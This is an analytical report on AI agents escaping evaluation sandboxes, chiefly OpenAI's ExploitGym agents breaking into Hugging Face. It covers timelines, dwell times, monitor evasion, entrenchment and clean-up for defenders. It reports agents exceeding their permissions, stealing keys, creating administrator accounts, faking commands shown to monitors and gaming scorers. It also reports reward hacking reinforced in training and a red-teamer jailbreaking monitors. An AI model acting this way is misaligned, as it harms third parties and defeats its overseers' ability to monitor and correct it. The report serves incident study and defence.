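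When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Meanwhile, the agents had gained further access to OpenAI's systems. At 08:46 on 13 July they stole the package server's signing key, and half an hour later they were using it to list the server's users and permissions. The next event in OpenAI's list is the alert of 19 July. Little is public about the six days between, except that entries on the message board continued.

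The alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. The following times come from OpenAI:

| Time | Time since alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package server |
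| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents start a privileged program on the cluster, and soon afterwards gain access to a copy of a machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | An agent takes over connection points that other agents in the test are using |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve a test challenge in the intended way |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

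The 956 secrets included the package server's master keys and credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An intruder may be able to use such credentials to interfere with the tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried this, but they could have had the credentials for almost three hours before anyone began to stop them. Agents also set up public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

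After the alert, OpenAI had 2 hours and 40 minutes to stop the agents before they had read the secrets. OpenAI says it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert", so the investigation probably took up most of the delay. The timing may have slowed the response, since the alert arrived at 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at weekends.

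The full response time that day was longer than 5 hours 34 minutes, since it also includes the misbehaviour before the alert. The halt only began at 17:37. OpenAI had completely blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but didn't report that all work with that family of research models was shut down until 23 July, and the clean-up took even longer.

The activity that set off this alert played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found the connection only because the investigation led its staff to files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among these files and contacted the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI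 might have taken much longer to find out if other agents hadn't set off an internal alert.

### The intervals

The table brings together the main intervals. All the times are OpenAI's except the last action at Hugging Face, which comes from Hugging Face.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the package server, 26 June 20:15 | Second new administrator account, 20:37 | 22 min |
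| Administrator rights, 26 June 20:15 | Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | 8 days 23 h 35 min |
| Rebuilt server online, 6 July 01:16 | Agents back on the internet, 8 July 00:06 | 46 h 50 min |
| Hugging Face users' credentials found, 10 July 09:41 | First leak from a Hugging Face server, 11 July 04:38 | 18 h 57 min |
| First leak, 11 July 04:38 | Hugging Face's own credentials on the message board, 05:04 | 26 min |
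| First leak, 11 July 04:38 | First command on a worker, 16:07 | 11 h 29 min |
| First command, 11 July 16:07 | Control across several clusters, early 12 July | Under 13 h |
| First command, 11 July 16:07 | Source code downloaded, 13 July 00:50 | 32 h 43 min |
| First leak, 11 July 04:38 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face, 13 July 14:14 | 57 h 36 min |
| First leak, 11 July 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | 8 days 7 h 25 min |
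| OpenAI's alert, 19 July 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| New administrator account, 19 July 16:48 | Responders delete it, 20 July 00:55 | 8 h 7 min |

The agents were slow to find new ways in, with gaps of nineteen and eleven hours, and some of their attempts failed. But once an agent had administrator rights or a leaked credential, it created a spare account or shared the discovery within half an hour, and hundreds of other agents could then build on it. A defender who waits to react until an agent gains a valuable credential has therefore missed the slowest part of the attack and may have only minutes to respond.

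### Eleven days, or ninety

OpenAI's dwell time, the time from first compromise to detection, depends on which event counts as the first compromise. The alert came on 19 July, about 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, 54 days after the first successful attack on the package server on 26 May, and 90 days after the first stray file on 20 April. The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was 14 days, so OpenAI did slightly better by the first measure and several times worse by the other two.

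For oversight of AI agents, 26 May seems the best starting date. By then agents had deliberately broken through a barrier that OpenAI had put there to contain them, and a company would want to know about that at once. If "compromise" is read strictly, the count starts on 26 June, when agents first took control of an administrator account, and comes to 23 days. OpenAI begins its account of the break-in on 8 July, which gives the shortest of these figures. That date suits a narrow question about the attack on Hugging Face, but it treats the clean-up of 5 and 6 July as a fresh start, even though agents returned to the same behaviour within a day of the tests resuming. The earliest candidate, the file of 20 April, is weak because agents wrote it without breaking into anything.

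The end of the period is just as debatable, because 19 July was not the first time that anyone at OpenAI noticed something. The table gives the dwell time in days for each start and each alarm:

| Start | To the alert of 27 June | To the incident of 5 July | To the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file, 20 April | 68 | 76 | 90 |
| First successful attack on the package server, 26 May | 32 | 40 | 54 |
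| First administrator rights, 26 June | About 1 | 9 | 23 |
| Return to the internet, 8 July | – | – | 11 |

This still leaves out the team that saw the message board in late May. If that counts as detection, the dwell time from 26 May was close to zero, and nearly all of the 54 days passed after somebody at OpenAI had seen the problem. A single dwell time doesn't show whether nobody saw the problem or somebody saw it and didn't act.

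The activity may also have started earlier. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Ali Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of reported OpenAI agents that targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. The agents seem to have been looking up health and trade statistics, and they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox. If they were OpenAI's, agents were evading their restrictions at least 110 days before the alert of 19 July, and some were still doing so weeks after the halt.

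## How far do figures from human intruders apply to AI agents?

In 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine, and the median intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days. Most of these intruders had to break in from outside, and all of them needed sleep. An AI agent working inside a company already has access and doesn't need sleep, and its operators can read its reasoning, which the intruders' victims could not do. Some of these differences leave operators less time than the human figures suggest, and others leave them more.

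### Access from the first minute

For an agent that helps staff write code, breakout time may be close to zero. According to 80,000 Hours' video commentary *Landmark new METR report* (2026), most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking permission, so the agents can do whatever their users can. Another commentary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, adds that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents' actions.

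An agent with an engineer's permissions can log in to a second machine within a second of starting to misbehave, and the login will look like ordinary work. Because spreading is then useless as a warning sign, operators have to watch for entrenchment itself, such as a new account or a copied key, and an agent with the necessary rights can start with that. This moves the detection deadline earlier, sometimes to before the misbehaviour begins, when the only help is a review that blocks each action until it is approved.

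Companies can exclude their most valuable assets from the access that agents inherit. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Where the rule exists, an agent with one engineer's permissions must still deceive or bypass someone to copy its own model, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

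An agent under evaluation starts with far less than a human intruder. It has a sandbox and a task, and must find a way out before it can spread. OpenAI's agents first attacked the package server on 8 May and first succeeded on 26 May, so the half-hour figure for criminals would have been much too pessimistic for them.

### No pauses, many copies

A person directing an attack stops to read results and decide what to do next. Sysdig, a cloud security company, points out that this leaves visible breaks in the timeline, whereas an autonomous agent doesn't pause. Defenders often catch up with human intruders during such breaks or overnight, so they must detect an agent sooner.

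Parallel copies probably matter more than stamina. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says that about an hour after the agents' message board began, an agent proposed a way to compute the answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the task. Another agent, whose own task was solvable, solved it properly and confirmed that its answer matched the computed one. All this took less than four hours.

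Criminal groups also divide their work, but they tend to sell what they find. These agents posted their discoveries where any of about 1,200 others could use them. Some risked their own runs by setting traps that would report on the automatic scorer only after those runs had ended, though the agent that started these experiments backed out of a riskier one near the end of its own run. When copies share discoveries this way, the deadline for detection depends on the fastest copy rather than a typical one.

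The sharing can continue after a run ends. Cotra says that the agents of 19 July found the earlier message board and managed to replace an impossible test program with an easier one, which their predecessors had tried and failed to do. Unlike a human intruder, who must break in again after being thrown out, a new agent starts inside. If it finds its predecessors' notes or accounts, overseers must detect it sooner than they had to detect its predecessors.

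### Logs, reasoning and the off switch

Operators of an AI agent have advantages that no victim of a human intruder has. They can record the agent's commands and often its written reasoning, and they can switch it off because they control the hardware it runs on. Being able to halt the agent quickly gives them more time to detect misbehavior before it is too late to stop the agent from entrenching itself. Records don't extend that time, but they can help operators detect the misbehavior sooner.

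An exercise at Anthropic shows how much it can help monitors to read an agent's reasoning. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside the company playing a hostile AI trying to start a rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also read Rein's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models that METR examined that spring could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so they would have had trouble planning such an attack without leaving a written record.

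But agents can falsify the transcript that a monitor checks. According to Cotra, more than a dozen of the July agents helped develop a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. They did not fake their reasoning, so investigators could read the plan to fake a command just before the fake command appeared. A monitor that checked only commands would have missed that plan.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any tampering. Anthropic (2026) tried new after-the-fact monitors on the record of an earlier incident, in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software on a public site during a test. The monitors missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the site as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

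METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes experiments in which one model reviewed the actions of another that was secretly pursuing a second task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. A company that tests a new model under an older monitor may therefore have less of an advantage than it would expect from its logs. The off switch works only on the operator's own machines, so if an agent leaves a program on somebody else's server, the program runs until that server's owner finds it.

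### Other incidents with published times

Investigators have published times for what an AI did in a few other incidents, which differed widely in how much people directed the AI. People were most involved in the spying operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a handful. The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm.

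Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Human operators approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. An agent that misbehaves on its own doesn't have to wait for such approvals. Some of the credentials Claude reported also didn't work, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. More reliable models may remove that delay.

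Human involvement is harder to see in a theft from May 2026. Clark (2026) describes in *AI agent at the wheel* how an attacker broke into an exposed server, took cloud credentials from it, used them to fetch a key to another machine and copied a database from there. Clark, who works for Sysdig, infers from the commands that an AI agent ran the later stages. One command included a planning note in Chinese ("see what else we can do"), and the commands separated their results in a way that helps a program read them but hardly helps a person.

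Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, although the published timeline spans almost 69 minutes. The attacker did nothing visible for 48 of those minutes, between leaving the first server and trying the stolen credentials. By Sysdig's own reasoning about pauses, a person may have been involved during that gap. Clark attributes it to the attacker moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. Once the credentials were in use, the database was gone within six minutes. A defender who expected the attack to advance steadily over an hour would have badly misjudged how much time was left.

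In the remaining cases, people gave the AI a task but didn't ask for the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. As part of a public contest, it had found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the contest's rules and searched for a hole in its sandbox until it could upload the result. Earlier models had given up at that point.

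The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave agents a hacking exercise and open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. This run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from the institute's technical paper. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

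A general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped the runs much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July, perhaps partly because the alert came on a Tuesday morning, while OpenAI's came before dawn on a Sunday.

Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In three sets of tests, models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it to them. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it before the site's security removed it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't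 noticed anything.

| Case | Who directed the AI | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | State-backed operators, who approved each escalation | Finding and exploiting a weakness | AI 1–4 h, people 2–10 min |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The same operators | Copying a database and creating a lasting account | AI 2–6 h, people 5–20 min |
| Database theft, May 2026 | An outside attacker, to an unknown extent | First connection to copied database | 69 min |
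| Database theft, May 2026 | The same attacker | First use of cloud credentials to copied database | 6 min |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI set the task, with orders to post only internally | Search for a way out of the sandbox | 1 h |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI set a hacking exercise; nobody chose real targets | First activity to alert | 2 to 3½ days |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | As above | Alert to halt of all runs | Under 1 h |
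| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic set hacking exercises; nobody chose real targets | Earliest April incident to discovery | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | As above | Malicious package online | About 1 h |

These times are measured between different events, so an average would be meaningless. Still, the harmful steps took minutes or hours, and discovery took days or months in cases where nobody was watching the runs live. As with human intruders, the data leave out cases that nobody has noticed.

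### Criminal or insider?

AI agents are usually compared to outside criminals, who break in, spread within minutes and want to be paid quickly. An insider already has valid access and can steal for months while appearing to do normal work. The closest figure in Mandiant's data is for North Korean IT workers, who went undetected for a median of 122 days. That figure is an imperfect guide to insiders in general, because these workers want to keep their jobs.

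An internal coding agent is more like the insider, because it has a colleague's permissions and its misbehaviour is mixed in with useful work. But it would probably be noticed in less than 122 days, because an agent's actions and written reasoning can be recorded more fully than an employee's. Rein's estimate comes closer. Rein thought that a seriously misaligned Claude would have a good chance of getting away with any one action, but would need many to achieve anything substantial, and that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks. This is one person's judgement of one company in early 2026, but it takes account of monitors built to watch agents. The insider comparison gives no reason to expect slower harm, since an agent that already has access can act faster than a criminal who must first break in.

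A company needs to compare an agent under evaluation with both outside criminals and insiders. The agent must break out of a sandbox, as a criminal must break into a network, and it may progress slowly until it finds a credential. But its activity can go unnoticed for as long as an insider's, because its operators have told it to hack and an alarm looks to them like a sign that the test is going well. OpenAI's dwell time was 54 days from the first successful attack on the package server, and a fourth incident at Anthropic went unnoticed from January to August.

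The evidence of these incidents was in transcripts that nobody had read, so the long delays don't imply that the agents were good at hiding. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal evidence, and it found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Its search missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. A company hunting a human insider, by contrast, may have to reconstruct months of activity from partial records. For AI agents, reading transcripts as they arrive could remove most of the delay.

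Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's tests, distinguishes an agent that is itself the attacker from one that outsiders exploit as a way in. Outsiders can hijack a company's agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read. A hijacked agent works for a criminal in a hurry and already has an insider's access, so the 29 minutes for criminals is too long to allow. The attackers in the espionage campaign and the May theft used their own agents, which had to get in first, so neither case shows how fast a hijacked internal agent would be. However, if the outsider has to send the hijacked agent further instructions, defenders can also look for that traffic.

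### METR's assessment of four companies

Before the July events, METR had tried to judge how long a misbehaving agent could last inside an AI company. Its Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

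The evidence on means came from benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. For motive, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks or deceived people. Agents did this routinely on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Rein's exercise supplied much of the evidence on opportunity.

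METR then considered how much scrutiny a rogue deployment could withstand. The lowest level of scrutiny is casual contact with the person using the agent. At all four companies, agents could plausibly take about as much computing power as that person had access to, run more agents on it and keep the person from noticing. At Anthropic, Rein found enough unwatched capacity to run roughly one copy of a leading model.

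Routine monitoring was a harder obstacle, mainly because the agents were bad at evading it. Rein found that changing a single setting made the monitors much more likely to skip an agent's activity, which Anthropic fixed within a day. Simple jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, also worked on the monitor, even after Rein had warned it about them. But models did poorly when they tried to evade monitoring themselves. Some hid secrets in Base64, a standard data encoding that the monitoring model could read just as easily. Rein also wrote 16 attack strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and the company's best models could barely tell them apart.

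The highest level is an active investigation or a high-priority shutdown, which METR thought no sizeable deployment could withstand. The agents would have had to keep transcripts, cloud records, bills and credentials consistent with one another, and a single mistake could have exposed them.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its assessment. Companies could leave without a public record of their participation, so the four that stayed may be better prepared than others. Companies could also remove private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher testing its monitors from the inside. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

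### What July adds to METR's finding

The July agents were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, because OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running. But it didn't know that hundreds of them had abandoned their tasks to jointly attack another company. The scale of the attack went well beyond the small deployments that METR had thought plausible in March.

The OpenAI incident neither contradicts nor confirms METR's view that agents could not survive a determined shutdown. The agents lasted for weeks without having to resist one, because OpenAI let the June run continue and restarted the tests in July. Responders began stopping runs on 19 July, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents had prepared for this. METR's reassurance holds only if a company recognises that its agents are misbehaving and acts to stop them.

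The evidence on agents' skill is mixed. METR had found agents weak at strategy and at anticipating an opponent, and the July agents showed the same weakness. They had a cheat that would have worked within four hours, then spent five days trying to hide it from a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. But they organised themselves better than the spring results would suggest. Coordinating agents told others when to attack and when to hold back so that they wouldn't get in each other's way, and most obeyed. Many agents developed the method for faking commands by improving one another's attempts, which a test of a single agent would not reveal.

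An agent can also have a lasting effect without a robust deployment. OpenAI quickly closed the contest submission that its long-running model had made on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

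## Which entrenchment steps can be undone?

Most entrenchment steps are easier to reverse than the spread of information. Staff can delete a spare account in seconds, though they may have to rebuild a whole cluster of machines if an agent has had administrator rights there. They can't make data private again once it has left the network. Similarly, OpenAI could close its model's contest submission, but the other contestants still knew the method.

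The table sorts the steps by the work it takes to reverse them. It includes times from OpenAI's July clean-up where OpenAI has published them.

| Group | Step | What undoing it takes | How long | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to undo | Running program or session | Stop it | Seconds, once staff decide to | Programs it started elsewhere |
| Cheap to undo | New account | Delete it | Seconds, though one at OpenAI lasted 8 h 7 min | Keys and certificates its holder made |
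| Cheap to undo | Single stolen credential | Cancel it and issue another | Minutes, plus updates to programs that use it | Whatever the thief copied or changed with it |
| Undone only by rebuilding | Administrator control of a server or cluster | Erase it and reinstall from clean copies | 5 h 26 min for one server at OpenAI; no published time for a cluster | The flaw that let the agent in, or another one |
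| Undone only by rebuilding | Stolen signing key | Replace it and reject everything it signed | No published time | Accounts made with forged credentials |
| Undone only by rebuilding | Tampered software cache | Empty it and reinstall every machine that used it | No published time | Machines that nobody knew had used it |
| Undone only by rebuilding | Implant on a device that staff can't inspect | Replace the device or all its software | No published time | Implants on similar devices |
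| Undone only by rebuilding | Behaviour learned in training | Return to an earlier version of the model and retrain | 10 days at OpenAI just to find and stop every copy | Other models trained from the affected one |
| Irreversible | Private data read or published | Impossible; owners can only limit its use | – | Unknown copies |
| Irreversible | Model weights copied outside | Impossible | – | A working model beyond its owner's control |
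| Irreversible | Last backup destroyed | Impossible; owners must recreate the data | – | Gaps that nobody can fill |
| Irreversible | Harm to third parties | Impossible; the operator can warn and compensate them | – | The harm itself |

How easily a step can be undone depends on the circumstances. Staff can easily delete an account only if they know it exists, and deleting a backup does lasting damage only if there was no other copy.

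### Deleted accounts and a leftover key

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed the agents' 22 administrator accounts, shut down six pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster), and disabled 311 repositories on the package server where agents had been posting messages. Such work is quick once someone has decided to do it.

Deleting accounts could not keep the agents out, as OpenAI had learned the day before, when new agents reused a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. The key was encrypted, but the earlier agents had left the means to decrypt it in the same openly readable storage, along with a program for forging credentials. The server accepted the new agents' forged credential because its signature was correct.

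If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion on 18 July and deleted every account the agents had made, the agents of 19 July would still have become administrators, because they used the key and didn't need those accounts. Staff would have had to replace the key, which would also have cancelled every genuine credential it had signed, so all legitimate users and programs would have needed new ones. Staff would also have had to search the storage for anything else an intruder could use. On 9 July, for example, agents had obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. These tokens gave only low-level access, and attempts to use them to gain administrator rights failed, but they would have stayed valid for months after any evaluation run ended.

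Human intruders can similarly enter through a foothold that another group established, which Mandiant calls "prior compromise." This accounted for 10% of the 2025 intrusions whose origin Mandiant could identify. In ransomware cases the share was 30%, double the previous year's. A company that removes an intruder but overlooks the foothold may therefore soon have another intruder.

Replacing passwords can fail too. Kutscher reports that some attackers exploit badly configured certificate systems to create administrator accounts that survive a password change. A certificate is a separate proof of identity, so it keeps working until someone cancels it. Responders who delete accounts and change passwords may contain an intruder temporarily, but they have removed the intruder only if no other credential still works.

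### What a rebuild has to replace

An administrator can alter any program on a machine, including those staff use to look for intruders. Once an agent has had administrator rights, staff can no longer trust checks run on that machine, and the safest course is to erase it and reinstall everything from a clean copy. OpenAI did this with the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began to rebuild the cluster, the cloud service that managed it, a database and the storage, and it removed the package server from the research environment. OpenAI has not published how long the rebuild took or what it cost.

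Tampering with shared software can mean that many more machines need cleaning up. Beginning on 9 July, agents exploited a flaw to make the package server fetch software they had prepared and store it in its cache of local copies under the name of a trusted test program. Any machine that then requested the trusted program would have received and run the agents' version. The agents hoped that the machine they were supposed to break into would request it, which would have let them control that machine and pass their test.

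OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the altered software. If one had, emptying the cache would not have been enough, because the agents' program would already have been running elsewhere. Staff would have needed a record of every machine that had fetched the software since the change. Without one, they would have had to treat every machine that could have fetched it as compromised.

Network devices lack security software and often have little storage, so investigators may find few traces to confirm that an intruder is there, let alone that the intruder has gone. Attackers also target hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes hidden programs and whole unauthorised virtual machines at this level, below the servers that staff normally check. These programs and machines routinely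 survive both clean-up and restarts.

### Did Hugging Face rebuild a third of its infrastructure?

Hugging Face didn't say in its July disclosure how much of its infrastructure it rebuilt, but it did say it had begun replacing credentials beyond the affected ones as a precaution. The figure of a third comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem and former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, repeats the figure and attributes it to Hugging Face. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, which draws on the post-mortem, also gives this figure.

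The figure is credible, since Lee says the team that lived through the incident reviewed the post-mortem. But these accounts come from the same source, so they don't confirm each other. A "third of its infrastructure" could mean a third of the machines, the clusters or the computing capacity, which would involve quite different amounts of work.

The agents had scattered pieces of code from their security tests around Hugging Face's network. The code was harmless, but it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder deep inside an operating system. Whenever responders couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the machine, and the work took longer than they had expected (as iTnews reports). The agents apparently hadn't meant to confuse anyone, but the leftover code delayed Hugging Face much as deliberate decoys would have.

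Rebuilding a machine that is probably clean can be sensible, because a single surviving implant could let the intruder undo the rest of the clean-up. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten machines look doubtful and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of hiding a working implant. If responders leave all ten alone, the chance that at least one implant survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that chance below 5% by inspection alone, they would have to be about 99.5% sure that each machine is clean, and reinstalling all ten may well be quicker.

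The chance of an implant staying hidden depends partly on how reliable the records are. Lee describes the agents' recorded actions at Hugging Face as full of monologues and invented evidence, and concludes that rebuilding from known-good copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly fictional. That seems right for deciding which machines to reinstall, but rebuilding doesn't reveal what the agents took, because a new machine contains no evidence of what they copied from the old one.

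A rebuild also needs a copy of the software that the intruder hasn't altered. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and propose merging the change into the company's software. They also triggered the automatic tests for such proposals, which ran a program of theirs that made an outside connection. The proposal was a draft, and it closed without anyone merging it. Hugging Face later verified that its published packages and container images, the ready-made bundles from which it starts programs, were clean. If the agents had altered those bundles unnoticed, every rebuilt machine would have included their changes.

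### A copied key and a copied secret

Replacing a stolen key works because a key is useful only while some system accepts it. The key's owner controls that system and can set it to reject the old key without finding the thief or destroying the thief's copy. Two of the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files on 20 July had already been revoked in this way.

A secret in the everyday sense is different, because its value depends on other people not knowing it. The owner of a private file can delete every copy on their own machines and ask websites to remove it, but can't erase it from the memory of someone who has read it or from a disk nobody has told them about.

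Programmers also call passwords and keys "secrets", and most of the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July were probably of this replaceable kind. Replacing that many takes work, because staff must find every program that uses each credential and give it the new one, or the program stops. At Hugging Face, the agents took dozens of keys to outside services. A company can ask such a service to cancel a key but can't always cancel it alone.

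Replacing a key also doesn't delete copies an intruder has already made with it, such as a copy of a database. Similarly, the agents downloaded encrypted data from Hugging Face's cloud storage, and anyone who has both that data and its key can read it permanently, even if Hugging Face changes the key for its own copy.

Besides the company's source code, the agents took several things from Hugging Face that nobody can make unknown:

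- They copied a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym, first to an outside server and then into OpenAI's own environment.
- They encrypted a smaller private CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset.
- One agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

How much a leak matters depends on what the information was for. If the solutions to a security test leak, its owners can restore the test by writing new tasks, though this is expensive. Hugging Face can look for flaws in its source code and fix them before someone with the stolen copy exploits them. But a person whose medical records leak can't repair the harm in a similar way. The agents' interest in test solutions probably limited the damage, since the private datasets that OpenAI identifies came from CyberGym and from an evaluation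 of AI models.

Even this much took weeks to become clear. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. Lee wrote, in an account published with the post-mortem in late July, that no user data was taken. But in August, OpenAI described private rows, private archives and a file from a user's account. A victim that has to notify its customers in the first week may therefore overstate or understate what was taken. Mandiant warns that organisations that can't prove how far an intruder got may have to disclose a theft of everything within reach.

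Unlike an access key, a copy of a model's weights can't be revoked by the developer, because it can run on any suitable computer without the developer's systems. Developers might persuade a server's owner to switch off one copy, but they couldn't show that it was the last. OpenAI describes no theft of weights in July, but its responders moved the affected model's saved versions into restricted storage, deleted the copies in the original locations and began to change the encryption keys. These measures make later theft harder but wouldn't undo a theft that had already happened.

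### Backups and logs

Whether a loss is permanent can depend on decisions made months earlier. If an agent or a criminal deletes a company's database, the company loses the data permanently unless it has a sound backup, which would limit the loss to some hours of work.

Ransomware groups know this and now practise what Mandiant calls recovery denial. They map where the victim stores its backups, collect the encryption settings and then delete the copies in the cloud and on local machines. Some encrypt the storage beneath a hypervisor, which disables all its virtual machines at once. Others take over the system that checks everyone's identity and lock the defenders out of their emergency accounts, so the victim may be unable to log in to carry out even a good recovery plan.

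Mandiant advises companies to keep backups offline or in storage that nobody can alter, and to manage them with separate accounts so that an administrator of the main network cannot control them. It also recommends an isolated place where staff can clean and check restored systems before reconnecting them, because the intruder may otherwise infect them again. OpenAI's account does not mention any attack on backups, but its agents did gain administrator rights over a cluster. Where such rights extend to the backups, the backups are safe only as long as the agents have no reason to delete them.

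A backup also has to be older than the intrusion, or staff may restore the intruder along with the data. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, so a company that kept only seven days of backups would have had no copy from before the break-in at least half the time. At the time of the July alert, OpenAI would have needed a backup at least 54 days old to have a clean copy from before the first successful attack on the package server.

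Investigators need logs to reconstruct an intrusion, just as companies need backups to restore data. The average BRICKSTORM case lasts 393 days, so a victim that keeps logs for 90 days has lost the record of the first 303, more than three-quarters of the intrusion. According to Google Cloud, the traces of the first break-in no longer existed in many of these cases. Without them, a company can rebuild its machines perfectly and still not close the route the attacker used to get in.

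OpenAI's case came close to this limit. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after exactly 90 days, the record of the earliest file it has traced to the agents would have expired four hours before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI hasn't said how long it keeps its logs. It preserved the old package server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July, which probably helped it reconstruct the spring's events. Anthropic could not have found its fourth incident, which went unnoticed from January to August, if it had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days.

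Keeping logs for longer helps only if the intruder can't edit them. Mandiant recommends sending them to a central store immediately, which preserves the evidence. It also recommends raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs, which can expose an intruder who cut them off to hide.

### Behaviour learned in training

A rebuilt network can still run the same model. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. If an agent succeeds by breaking a rule and the scorer doesn't detect it, training reinforces the rule-breaking. The agent's method can then persist after its run ends, in every later agent that uses those weights.

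In May and June, while the first message board and the unauthorised route to the internet existed, OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied that and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, which the site didn't allow. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

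OpenAI later searched the transcripts of one training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

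In the July clean-up, staff removed everything the earlier agents had written, but not the agents' tendency to look for a channel for messages. Within three days of the rebuild, agents had replaced the erased message board. The old board consisted of files, whereas the new one hid its messages in folder names.

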